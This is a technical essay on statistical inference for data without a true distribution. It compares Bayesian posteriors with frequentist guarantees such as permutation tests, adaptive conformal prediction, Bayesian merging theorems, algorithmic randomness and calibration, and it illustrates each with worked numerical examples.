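An experimenter who wants to make a fair coin look biased can keep tossing it until the 95% posterior interval excludes 1/2. With a uniform prior and unlimited time, this is certain to happen. The Bayesian then reports the same interval as if the number of tosses had been fixed in advance. A frequentist would correct for the repeated looks at the data because they increase the chance of a false positive. With normal data, testing at the 5% level after each fifth of the sample raises that chance to about 14%.

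Bayesians reply that anyone who thinks the coin may be exactly fair should give $\theta = 1/2$ its own prior weight. Suppose it gets half the prior probability, and the other half is spread uniformly from 0 to 1. Then, if the coin is fair, the probability that the posterior odds against fairness ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1/20, however long the experimenter keeps tossing. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help someone already committed to a uniform prior alone.

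Both the criticism and the reply use probabilities under a fair coin, so neither applies directly when the data have no true distribution. But the choice of when to stop can still mislead people in that case. In the doubling-block sequence, an analyst can get a posterior mean near 2/3 or near 1/3 by choosing which kind of block to finish on, and the posterior does not depend on why the analyst stopped.

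### A p-value is also a function of fixed data

Clarke and Chanda treat a posterior as just a map from data to probabilities. They reject the objection that a frequentist procedure could likewise be treated as a map from data to a sampling distribution, because frequentists regard the likelihood as a real probability model under repeated sampling.

That seems to apply a double standard. The p-value of 0.073 is the share of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 tosses that contain at least nine heads. One can find it by counting, without assuming that a coin produced the observed string. Clarke and Chanda let a Bayesian use a likelihood without believing that it describes the data generator, so they should let a frequentist use a sampling distribution on the same terms. (Neither the p-value nor the posterior is then evidence about a real chance of heads.)

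A p-value requires a list of the other results that might have occurred, which depends on the stopping plan, whereas a posterior requires only a prior and the likelihood of the observed result.

### Randomness that the investigator supplies

Frequentists also have methods in which the sampling distribution is real but the data values have no distribution. In survey sampling, for example, the population is a fixed list of numbers, and the surveyor chooses at random which ones to look at.

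Take the first 1,023 terms of the doubling-block sequence as the population. Exactly one third of them are ones. If a surveyor draws 100 terms at random without replacement, the share of ones in the sample has mean 1/3 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}{100}\cdot\frac{923}{1022}} \approx 0.045.$$

An interval of about 0.09 on either side of the sample share will therefore contain the population share in roughly 95% of possible samples. This result does not require assuming that a probability law produced the sequence. The guarantee covers only the population the surveyor drew from, so it doesn't extend to later terms.

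Randomized experiments work in a similar way. Suppose a farmer has eight plots, chooses four of them at random and fertilises those. The fertilised plots yield 12, 15, 17 and 19 units, and the others yield 8, 10, 11 and 14. The difference in means is 5. If the fertiliser has no effect on any plot, each plot would have had the same yield whichever plots the farmer chose, so we can calculate the difference in means for every possible choice of four plots.

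There are 70 ways to choose four plots out of eight. The observed choice has a total yield of 63. The only other choice with a total of at least 63 is the one with yields of 14, 15, 17 and 19, which total 65. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. This permutation test treats the eight yields as fixed numbers, and the only probability it uses is the 1/70 chance that the farmer's lottery gave each choice.

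An algorithm can also supply the randomness. Clarke and Chanda describe one example, the Count-Min sketch, which estimates how often each item has appeared in a stream too long to store. A randomly chosen hash function assigns each item to one of $w$ counters. Items that share a counter inflate each other's counts, but after $n$ arrivals the expected excess for any item is at most $n/w$, so the excess is above $2n/w$ with probability at most 1/2. With ten independent hash functions and ten sets of counters, the smallest of an item's ten counts is too high by more than $2n/w$ with probability at most 1/1,024. This guarantee holds for any fixed stream, and it is frequentist because it concerns how often the procedure would fail over repeated choices of the hash functions.

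These methods show that frequentists don't always need a distribution for the data. But they don't cover predicting the next term of an observational stream, which is Clarke and Chanda's main interest, because nobody chooses that term at random.

### Expansions that hold for any data

Kuchibhotla (2018), in *Deterministic Inequalities for Smooth M-estimators*, comes close to providing a frequentist counterpart to Chen's theorem. An M-estimator is the parameter value with the lowest average loss on the data, and includes least squares and maximum likelihood. The classical proof that such estimates are approximately normal in repeated samples combines calculus with probability. The calculus shows that the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

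$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 \approx -\frac{Z}{Q},$$

where $\theta_0$ is a reference value, and $Z$ and $Q$ are the slope and curvature of the average loss at $\theta_0$. Probability theory then shows that the right-hand side is approximately normal.

Kuchibhotla proves explicit bounds, valid for any data, on the error in the calculus step. In the version for convex losses with one parameter, let $\delta = 1.5\,|Z/Q|$ and let $C$ be the largest factor by which the curvature of any observation's loss changes over a distance of at most $\delta$. If $C$ is at most 4/3, then $\hat\theta$ exists, its distance from $\theta_0$ is between $\delta/2$ and $\delta$, and the approximation error is at most $(C-1)\delta$.

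We can check the approximation on the 9 heads and 3 tails. Let $\theta$ now be the log odds of heads, and take $\theta_0 = 1$. Then $Z = -0.0189$ and $Q = 0.1966$, so the approximate estimate is 1.096. The exact estimate is $\ln 3$, or 1.099. The error is about a tenth of the theorem's upper bound of 0.023.

The reference value can be the estimate from the full data set rather than a true parameter. The formula then approximates how much leaving out some observations changes the estimate, as in cross-validation. In Kuchibhotla's account, randomness matters only for controlling the averages in the formula.

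Kuchibhotla's theorems don't produce a bell curve, because the estimate from a fixed data set is a single number. An estimate has a sampling distribution only if $Z$ varies at random. So Clarke and Chanda are right that frequentists have no theorem with the same conclusion as Chen's. But with a flat prior, the bell curve in Chen's theorem is the shape of the likelihood, and frequentists use the likelihood too.

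### Coverage on any sequence

Conformal prediction turns point forecasts into intervals or sets that contain the outcome at a chosen rate. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, describes the standard version as picking the test point at random from a fixed collection of points. For example, if one of 20 different forecast errors is hidden at random, it has a 1/20 chance of being the largest, and otherwise it is no larger than the largest of the other 19. An interval that extends by the largest of those 19 errors on either side of the forecast therefore contains the outcome with probability 95%.

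In a stream, however, the hidden point is always the next one. The guarantee then requires exchangeability, and even a slight drift in the data breaks it. Srinivas notes that no useful guarantee is possible for a single forecast on arbitrary data, since the interval would have to cover essentially every possible value. One can still control the share of misses over many forecasts.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a very simple way to do this. Suppose the target is a miss rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. At each step the method takes recent forecast errors and uses their $1-\alpha_t$ quantile as the half-width of the next interval. It then updates the working level $\alpha_t$ by

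$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

The working level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the method outputs the whole line, so there is no miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the method outputs the empty set, so there is a miss and the level falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts then gives

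$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the working level starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 10,000 forecasts, the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 100 forecasts, the bound is 1.81, which is too large to rule out any miss rate. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the bound holds for any data, including share prices, the doubling-block sequence and data that respond to the forecasts.

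Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They compared it with a version that kept the working level fixed at 0.1, and plotted four stocks for which the fixed version clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, the fixed version's coverage fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's stayed close to the target. They got a similar result with data from the 2020 presidential election for about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone, where the fixed version's coverage dropped whenever the time zone changed.

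Clarke and Chanda include conformal prediction among the methods usable on M-open data. This is hard to reconcile with their doubt about whether frequentist methods apply to such data at all, because conformal prediction aims for coverage, which is a frequentist criterion.

### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, extend the idea from coverage to other properties, such as bias. They call forecasts unbiased on a sequence if the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome goes to zero. The fading-memory rule's forecasts are unbiased in this sense because each update changes the forecast by a tenth of the last error, so the errors add up to ten times the total change in the forecast. If the first forecast is 1/2, the average forecast after $T$ terms is within $5/T$ of the share of ones, on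 every sequence of zeros and ones.

The rule of succession has no such guarantee. Over the first 1,023 terms of the doubling-block sequence, its average forecast is 0.49, while the share of ones is 0.33. Over the first 2,047 terms, the figures are 0.51 and 0.67. Its regret is still only a few nats. Angelopoulos and colleagues show more generally that neither low regret nor low bias implies the other.

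Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, identify a stronger kind of regret bound that does imply coverage. Their method also has a surprising connection to Bayes' rule. It imagines a bettor who divides money between two assets. The first pays $1/\alpha$ per unit after a miss and nothing after a hit. The second pays $1/(1-\alpha)$ after a hit and nothing after a miss. After $m$ misses in $T$ forecasts, someone who always puts a share $\lambda$ into the first asset has turned one unit of money into

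$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right)^m\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\right)^{T-m}.$$

This is the probability that a coin with chance $\lambda$ gives the record of misses, divided by the probability that a coin with chance $\alpha$ gives it. The method averages over $\lambda$, weighting each value by its prior weight times this amount, which is Bayes' rule for the coin model. With the Jeffreys prior, the share for the next round is $(m+\tfrac12)/(T+1)$.

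The half-width of the next interval is the bettor's net stake on a miss. A miss occurs when the forecast error exceeds the half-width, so the bettor can win a lot from a miss only if the error is large. If the miss rate stayed away from $\alpha$, the bettor's wealth would grow exponentially, which is impossible if the errors grow no faster than some power of time. So the miss rate converges to $\alpha$. The Bayesian mixture gives this frequentist guarantee without assuming that the misses behave like independent coin flips.

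Some newer papers study more than overall coverage. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies coverage within groups, such as urban and rural counties, for arbitrary sequences. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner who sees an outcome only by querying it, which means giving up the chance to predict it. An adversary fixes the whole stream in advance, and the learner aims to control the expected coverage rate and the expected number of queries. Since the stream is fixed, those expectations are over the learner's random choices, as in a survey.

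### What long-run coverage leaves out

A forecaster who knows nothing about the data can miss exactly 10% of the time by predicting the whole line nine times, then the empty set once, and repeating. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use sets like these to show that average coverage can be correct even when coverage is bad at every step. Low bias doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. A forecaster who always repeats the last outcome is almost exactly unbiased on any sequence of zeros and ones, but gets every term after the first wrong when the sequence alternates.

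One could also require the intervals to be short, but on arbitrary data this can reduce coverage. Srinivas compares a forecaster with the shortest fixed interval that would have achieved the target coverage in hindsight. If the data are exchangeable, the forecaster can match that interval's length with only a vanishing loss of coverage. On arbitrary sequences, keeping the intervals within a constant multiple of that length can force the forecaster to miss several times as often as the target allows. Under log loss, regret is almost no worse on arbitrary sequences than on exchangeable data.

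Liang and colleagues want coverage to be correct at each step, given the past. To define this, they reintroduce a probability distribution, assuming that the observations are independent but that their distribution may drift or jump. Their method recalibrates when it detects an unusual run of hits or misses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that if the data may be deterministic, some form of long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for.

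Enforcing long-run coverage can make individual forecasts worse even when the data are well behaved. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares forecasters with an ideal one that uses the true distribution and misses with probability exactly 0.1 each time. Over a million independent observations, the ideal forecaster's number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method with a step size of 0.005 always keeps the total within 181 of its target, so it often makes its intervals too wide or too narrow just to correct the count.

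Gui and colleagues show that individual forecasts must get worse if the permitted gap between the miss rate and its target shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. At that rate or slower, a forecaster can stay within the gap on every sequence and still learn from independent data at the best possible rate. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the total number of misses is about to break the limit.

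### Where the probability comes from

After 1,023 terms of the doubling-block sequence, a Bayesian with the coin model and a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.334 that the next term is a one. A frequentist who won't assume a distribution for the stream can't give a probability for that term. This is the part of Clarke and Chanda's contrast that remains valid. The Bayesian's probability for a single future observation comes from the prior and the likelihood, so it doesn't require the data to have a true distribution. But nothing about how the data are generated guarantees that it is accurate, and here the next 1,024 terms are all ones.

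Frequentist probabilities must come from something repeatable, such as the random selection of a survey sample, an algorithm's random choices or draws from an assumed distribution. When nothing can be repeated, frequentists can still count the forecasts that miss and prove limits on that count that hold for every sequence. These limits apply to a long run of forecasts, not to the next one, but they are as much about fixed data as any result in the deterministic-input view.

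## What the convergence of a posterior predictive distribution shows

With the alternating sequence, the coin model's forecasts approach 1/2, but with the doubling-block sequence they never settle. Clarke and Chanda would prefer forecasts not to settle when the data have no distribution. They argue that if the posterior predictive distribution approaches one member of the model family, it is as if the data eventually had a distribution. But they concede that no theorem supports this inference, and they describe the wish to avoid a limit as only "intuitively reasonable". The classical theorems establish the converse, that if the data have a distribution, the forecasts approach it.

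### Guarantees that begin with a distribution

Doob's theorem follows from a more general result that Paul Lévy published in 1937. Lévy's result covers any yes-or-no question about an infinite data stream, such as whether the long-run share of ones is below 0.4. As the data come in, a Bayesian's probability for the right answer tends to one, except on a set of sequences to which the Bayesian gives probability zero. Zaffora Blando stresses in *Pride and Probability* that this convergence has no outside guarantee. The theorem describes what coherent people must expect of themselves, and that expectation may be wrong.

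David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two forecasters in 1962. Call their probabilities $P$ and $Q$, and suppose that $Q$ gives positive probability to every event to which $P$ does. (In the usual terminology, $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$.) Then

$$\sup_A \,\bigl|\,Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\bigr| \to 0$$

with probability one under $P$. The supremum runs over all events, including events about the infinite future, so the two forecasters end up agreeing about everything. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved the converse, that merging in this sense requires absolute continuity.

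$P$ can describe another person's beliefs or the true distribution, as Zaffora Blando explains in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*. If $P$ is the true distribution, the theorem refers to the truth in both the condition on $Q$ and the phrase "with probability one under $P$". If $P$ and $Q$ are both only beliefs, the theorem predicts agreement but not accuracy. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that both people can be certain their opinions will merge only if the condition also holds with $P$ and $Q$ swapped.

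Absolute continuity is a strong condition. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin whose chance of a one is 1/3. The share of ones then tends to exactly 1/3 with probability one, but a statistician with a uniform prior on the chance gives that event probability zero, and no finite number of tosses will change this. The largest difference between the statistician's probability for an event and the true probability therefore stays at one. Even so, the statistician's forecast for the next toss approaches 1/3. Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies this weaker kind of merging, in which forecasts of the near future can agree without absolute continuity.

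Any data sequence can be treated as a draw from a point mass on itself, but the theorem then applies only if the forecaster gave that exact infinite sequence a positive probability in advance. For the alternating sequence, a statistician who gave strict alternation a prior weight of 0.01 meets this condition, but one who used only the coin model doesn't.

When the list of models is countable and the true one has prior weight $w$, the bound of $\ln(1/w)$ is more informative because it limits the number of bad forecasts. Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the expected number of times the mixture's forecast is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$. If $w$ is 0.01, the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most 460, however long the data run.

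Hutter also bounds the cost of acting on the forecasts. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, and someone who knows the true distribution expects a total cost of $L$. With $D = \ln(1/w)$, a person who uses the mixture expects a total of at most

$$L + D + \sqrt{4LD + D^2}.$$

If $L$ is 100 mistakes and $w$ is 0.01, this comes to 148. The number of extra mistakes grows only like $\sqrt{L}$. On the alternating sequence, by contrast, someone who names the digit favoured by the coin model makes extra mistakes in proportion to $n$. Hutter's bound doesn't rule this out, because it is an average under a true distribution that has to be on the list.

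Even when the guarantee applies, a forecast can converge and still be badly wrong about rare events. In one of Hutter's examples, the true model assigns probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$ to a one at term $t$, and the only other model assigns it $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. If only zeros appear, neither model is ever refuted, and both keep a substantial weight. The difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability goes to zero, but with equal prior weights the forecast of a one at term 1,000 is about 440 times too high.

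### The same limit from different data

Suppose we see only that the forecasts have converged. For the rule of succession, we can work out exactly what follows. After $k$ ones in $n$ terms, the forecast differs from the share of ones by

$$\left|\frac{k+1}{n+2} - \frac{k}{n}\right| = \frac{|n-2k|}{n(n+2)} \le \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

So the forecasts converge if and only if the share of ones does, and to the same limit. Their convergence shows nothing else about the data. On the alternating sequence, the forecast is 0.495 after 99 terms and tends to 1/2. It also tends to 1/2 on the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ... and, with probability one, on tosses of a fair coin.

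Different forecasters can reach different limits on the same data. After 100 alternating terms, the forecaster who used a mixture of Markov chains gave probability 0.98 to the next term being a zero. As the sequence continues, the probability this forecaster gives to a zero after a one tends to 1. Convergence therefore does not show that the data came from the limiting distribution. If it did, the alternating sequence would consist both of fair coin tosses and of digits that each determine the next.

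Someone who defines probability as a limiting frequency could reply that the convergence shows that a one has probability 1/2. But von Mises also required the limiting frequency to stay the same among terms selected by a rule that depends only on earlier terms. The alternating sequence fails this test because the terms that follow a zero are all ones.

### A fair coin whose forecasts never settle

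Failure to converge is no better as evidence that the data lack a law. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, but the statistician allows only two models, $\theta = 1/3$ and $\theta = 2/3$, with equal prior weight. Each one doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each zero halves them, so after $k$ ones in $n$ tosses the log odds are

$$(2k-n)\ln 2.$$

The lead of ones over zeros, $2k-n$, is a random walk that keeps changing sign, as in Berk's example with coins of 1/4 and 3/4. After 1,000 tosses its standard deviation is about 32, and a lead of 32 gives odds of 4.3 billion to one. The odds are above a billion to one in about 36% of runs and above a million to one in about 55%.

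If $w$ is the weight of the second model, the forecast for the next toss is $(1+w)/3$. After 1,000 tosses, it is within 0.01 of either 1/3 or 2/3 in about 87% of runs. It will keep swinging between these values forever without settling at the right answer, 1/2, even though equal weights on the two models would give that forecast.

| Data | Models | Forecast of a one |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | All coins, uniform prior | Tends to 1/2 |
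| Alternating sequence | All coins, uniform prior | Tends to 1/2 |
| Fair coin tosses | Only 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Doubling-block sequence | All coins, uniform prior | Swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 |

Clarke and Chanda agree that a failure to converge doesn't imply that the data are M-open. That leaves little reason to want one.

### Ways to avoid a limit

Clarke and Chanda discuss three ways to think about convergence, the easiest of which is not to worry about it. If the data have no distribution, the forecasts needn't converge, and if they do, the limit is irrelevant to how the data arose. They call this view tidy "if perhaps unsatisfying", but it is the most convincing of the three because a limit reveals so little.

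Another suggestion is to treat each observation as having its own distribution, unrelated to the others. Nobody can put that into practice, so Clarke and Chanda approximate it by adding a separate random bias to each observation in a Gaussian process model. They hope this will improve predictions for data that have no distribution. Averaging over the biases leaves an ordinary Gaussian process with a constant mean $\gamma$ and a noise variance multiplied by $1+\delta^2$, where $\delta^2$ sets the size of the biases.

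Take the simplest case, in which the unknown function is a constant, its prior variance equals the original noise variance, and $\gamma$ is zero. The predicted value after $n$ observations is then

$$\frac{y_1 + \dots + y_n}{n + 1 + \delta^2}.$$

If ten observations average 6, the prediction is 5.5 without the biases and 4.0 with $\delta^2 = 4$. After 1,000 observations with the same average, the predictions are 5.99 and 5.97. The biases make the predictor adjust more slowly to the data, which may help it on real streams, but they don't prevent it from converging.

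The remaining suggestion is to stop the posterior variance from going to zero. Clarke and Chanda find this hard to formulate and don't pursue it, but note that limiting how much past data enters each posterior helps prevent convergence. Suppose a statistician applies the coin model to only the last ten terms. On the alternating sequence, which involves no chance, those terms always include five ones. The posterior is therefore Beta(6, 6) from term 10 onwards, with a constant standard deviation of 0.14, and the forecast stays at exactly 1/2. On fair coin tosses, the number of ones in the last ten keeps changing, so the forecast never converges.

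A better reason to forget old data is to keep up with change. In the doubling-block sequence, after ten ones in a row, the statistician who remembers only the last ten terms assigns probability 11/12 to the next term being a one.

Whether the convergence of forecasts commits people to a distribution depends on what they meant by the forecasts. People who bet at the coin model's rates, as de Finetti intended, believed before seeing any data that the share of ones would converge. Using the model as a tool doesn't require that belief at the start, and the convergence of the forecasts doesn't commit the user to it later.

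### Which sequences make forecasts converge

A theorem that holds "with probability one" doesn't specify the sequences on which it holds. Researchers in algorithmic randomness, a branch of the theory of computation, have recently identified those sequences for several theorems about Bayesian learning.

The starting point is a definition of when a single sequence is random relative to a distribution. The sequence must have every property that has probability one and that a computer program can test for. The definition is limited to testable properties because, as Zaffora Blando explains, no sequence of fair coin tosses could have every property that has probability one. For any given sequence, the property of differing from that sequence has probability one, and the sequence itself lacks it.

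In Per Martin-Löf's 1966 version, a test is a computable list of sets $U_1, U_2, \dots$ in which $U_n$ has probability at most $2^{-n}$. If a sequence belongs to one of these sets, a program must be able to confirm it from finitely many terms. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if, for every such test, it lies outside at least one of the sets. For a fair coin, let $U_n$ contain the sequences whose first $n$ terms alternate, starting with 0. The alternating sequence that starts with 0 belongs to all of these sets, so it isn't random relative to a fair coin, even though the coin model's forecasts converge to 1/2 on it. Schnorr randomness is slightly weaker because it considers only tests whose sets have probabilities that a program can calculate.

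Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, apply these ideas to Lévy's theorem. They consider quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average it can calculate. Among sequences that meet a weak randomness condition, the Schnorr random ones are exactly those on which a Bayesian's estimates of all such quantities converge to the truth. On some of these sequences, a program can calculate how many observations are enough for a given accuracy. For a wider class of quantities, they construct a setting in which, on every sequence where the estimates all converge, there is some quantity for which no program can calculate how many observations are enough.

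Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, give a similar result for forecasts of the next term. Let $P$ and $Q$ be computable and give every finite string a positive probability. They count $Q$ as close enough to $P$ at the start if the expected value of

$$\ln\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

under $P$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to $P$ exactly when, for every such $Q$, the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two forecasts for each next term add up to a finite total along that sequence.

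Any computable mixture that gives $P$ weight $w$ qualifies, because the logarithm never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$. The theorem therefore turns Hutter's statement about averages into one about individual sequences. The rule of succession doesn't qualify when $P$ is a fair coin, because the rule's expected log loss exceeds the coin's by an amount that grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$.

This is attractive to someone who doubts that data come from distributions, because a fixed sequence can be random relative to $P$ without anyone having drawn it from $P$. But it doesn't help with the running examples. A program can print either the alternating sequence or the doubling-block sequence, so each is random only relative to distributions that give that exact sequence a positive probability. Neither is random relative to the coin model with a uniform prior, yet the forecasts converge for the alternating sequence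 and not for the doubling-block sequence. Also, no finite record can show whether a real stream is random in this sense.

Random data don't guarantee convergence either. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that covers every computable distribution, and proved that its forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability one. But they don't do so on every Martin-Löf random sequence, which Hutter had listed as an open question. Huttegger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found an exact description of the sequences on which the forecasts converge.

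### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of those given 60%, and so on. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. The result also covers any infinite selection of days picked using only earlier information, such as the days after a dry day. Each day, the forecaster's expected error (the outcome minus the forecast) is zero. By a law of large numbers, the forecaster therefore assigns probability one to the average error over the selected days tending to zero.

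The rule of succession shows that this certainty can be misplaced. On the alternating sequence, its forecasts approach 1/2 and look calibrated over the whole sequence, but a one follows every zero, which the forecaster was certain wouldn't happen.

Dawid also proposed a principle for judging forecasts, which he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". As Vovk and Shen describe it in *Prequential Randomness*, the quality of a series of forecasts should depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on the probability model behind them. A stronger version also excludes the forecasts that the system would have made if the data had been different. Clarke and Chanda adopt an elementary form, that "evaluations of predictors should be disjoint from their construction". By that standard, they have no reason to care whether a predictor converges, because convergence alone involves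 no comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

Betting is one way to carry out such a test. Suppose an opponent starts with one unit of money, accepts the rule of succession's odds, and bets everything at every term that the sequence will alternate. After 20 terms of the alternating sequence, the opponent has 3.9 million units. The opponent doesn't need to know how anyone chose the forecasts or where the data came from.

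Vovk and Shen prove that, for computable tests, this approach gives the same result as a Bayesian one. Roughly, a betting strategy can win an unlimited amount against a record of forecasts and outcomes exactly when the outcomes are not random relative to any distribution that could have produced those forecasts. Someone who thinks no distribution exists therefore loses nothing by testing the forecasts directly.

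### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. The data generator that produced the alternating sequence against the rule of succession can make any such rule miscalibrated, because it always produces the digit to which the rule gave the lower probability (or a 0 after a forecast of exactly 1/2). Every forecast below 1/2 is then followed by a 1, and every other forecast by a 0. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and the forecasts in it are wrong by at least 1/2 on average.

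This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because a coherent forecaster gives the troublesome sequence probability zero. It also doesn't contradict the guarantees for adaptive conformal prediction and the fading-memory rule, which hold on every sequence but concern the average over all the forecasts. Calibration requires the right average at each forecast value.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided the problem in 1998 by letting the forecaster choose each forecast partly at random and assuming that the data generator has to fix the outcome without access to that choice. The forecaster can then be calibrated, to any desired accuracy, on every sequence.

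A simple method shows why this is possible. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and keeps a running total $R$ of the outcomes minus the forecasts for each value. The total can't be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so either some value has a total of exactly zero, or two neighbouring values, $p$ and $p+0.1$, have a positive total $R_1$ and a negative total $-R_2$ respectively. In the first case, the forecaster uses the value whose total is zero. In the second, the forecaster picks $p$ with probability $R_2/(R_1+R_2)$ and $p+0.1$ otherwise.

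Let $c = R_1R_2/(R_1+R_2)$. If the next outcome is $y$, the expected change in the sum of the squared totals is at most

$$2c\,(y-p) - 2c\,(y-p-0.1) + 1 = 0.2\,c + 1.$$

The outcome $y$ has cancelled, so no choice of $y$ by the data generator can make things worse. With a finer grid, the 0.2 shrinks, and each total stays small compared with the number of forecasts.

The only probability in this argument comes from the forecaster's random choices, much as the probability in a random sample comes from the surveyor's choices. The guarantee fails if the announced forecast affects the data, as a traffic report affects which roads drivers take. Because this method achieves good calibration without any model of the data, good calibration is weak evidence of understanding.

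### Whether Bayesians have to be overconfident

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism because they imply that Bayesians must be certain they will reach the truth, even on questions where failure is in one sense the typical result.

That sense comes from topology. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite string of digits to a growing sequence. A property is topologically typical if the second player can always make the infinite sequence have it, whatever the first player does. For example, the second player can keep the share of ones from converging by adding ever longer runs of ones and then of zeros. Failure to converge is therefore topologically typical, although it has probability zero for a fair coin.

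Belot applies this to open-minded Bayesians, whose probability for a hypothesis can still end up on either side of 1/2, whatever they have seen so far. Suppose a statistician wants to know whether a sequence eventually consists only of zeros, and gives half the prior weight to a fair coin tossed forever and half to a fair coin tossed $T$ times and followed by zeros, where $T = t$ has probability $1/((t+1)(t+2))$.

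On the doubling-block sequence, the statistician's probability that the terms will eventually all be zero is 0.11 after 7 terms, 0.86 after 15, 0.03 after 31 and above 0.999999 after 63. The probability keeps swinging like this forever, although the terms never become all zero. At every stage, the statistician is certain that the swings will stop. This failure is typical, because the second player in the game can always force such swings.

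Critics have questioned several steps. Simon Huttegger, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, answers the charge of irrationality by arguing that topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief, so there is no reason why a topologically typical set should be probable. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it gives the statistician no reason to expect success on the doubling-block sequence.

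Elga, in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that the argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who, like de Finetti, reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to all ravens being black and 1/2 to there being an exception, but probability zero to each particular raven being the first exception. However many black ravens they see, their probability that all are black stays at 1/2. They know this in advance, so they aren't certain of reaching the truth. The serious drawback is that they can't learn from seeing black ravens, however many they see.

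Lin draws the opposite lesson from such cases. In the raven problem, Lin justifies countable additivity by the norm that beliefs should converge to the truth, instead of deriving convergence from additivity.

Zaffora Blando instead asks which questions are vulnerable to Belot's argument. If a prior gives every finite string a positive probability, its estimates converge to the truth on every sequence for any quantity that finite data can determine as precisely as one likes, such as the number whose binary digits are the sequence itself. But every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some for which failure to converge is topologically typical. Convergence is guaranteed for the value of the next term, but only because the next observation reveals it. The probability that term 101 is a one converges to the truth when term 101 is observed, which is too late to help a forecaster.

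Belot's charge of arrogance applies to people who believe their prior. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended them by arguing that it makes no sense for them to ask why they should expect to avoid a set of sequences to which they give probability zero. Someone who uses a prior only as a tool isn't certain that the data will avoid that set, so the charge doesn't apply to them. But they also can't take reassurance from the convergence theorems, so they have to judge their forecasts by how well they do on the data.

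## How Bayesian predictors perform when no model is right

Most experiments on misspecified models use simulated data, because the experimenter then knows the true distribution and can measure each forecast's error exactly. These experiments don't cover data that have no true distribution. Tests on real data streams come closer to that case, but nobody knows what an ideal forecast would have been for those streams.

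### Near-certainty about models that are almost equally wrong

The forecasts for the fair coin, which kept swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, are an example of a more general pattern. Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that when two models are equally far from the truth but make different forecasts, the posterior probability of each tends to be close to 0 or 1 in large data sets, and chance determines which model gets the higher probability.

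Exact ties are rare in practice, so the case where one model is slightly better matters more. Yang and Zhu compare two models of a coin, with chances of heads of 0.42 and 0.6, when the true chance is 0.5. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth and eventually gets all the posterior probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. This error occurs in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

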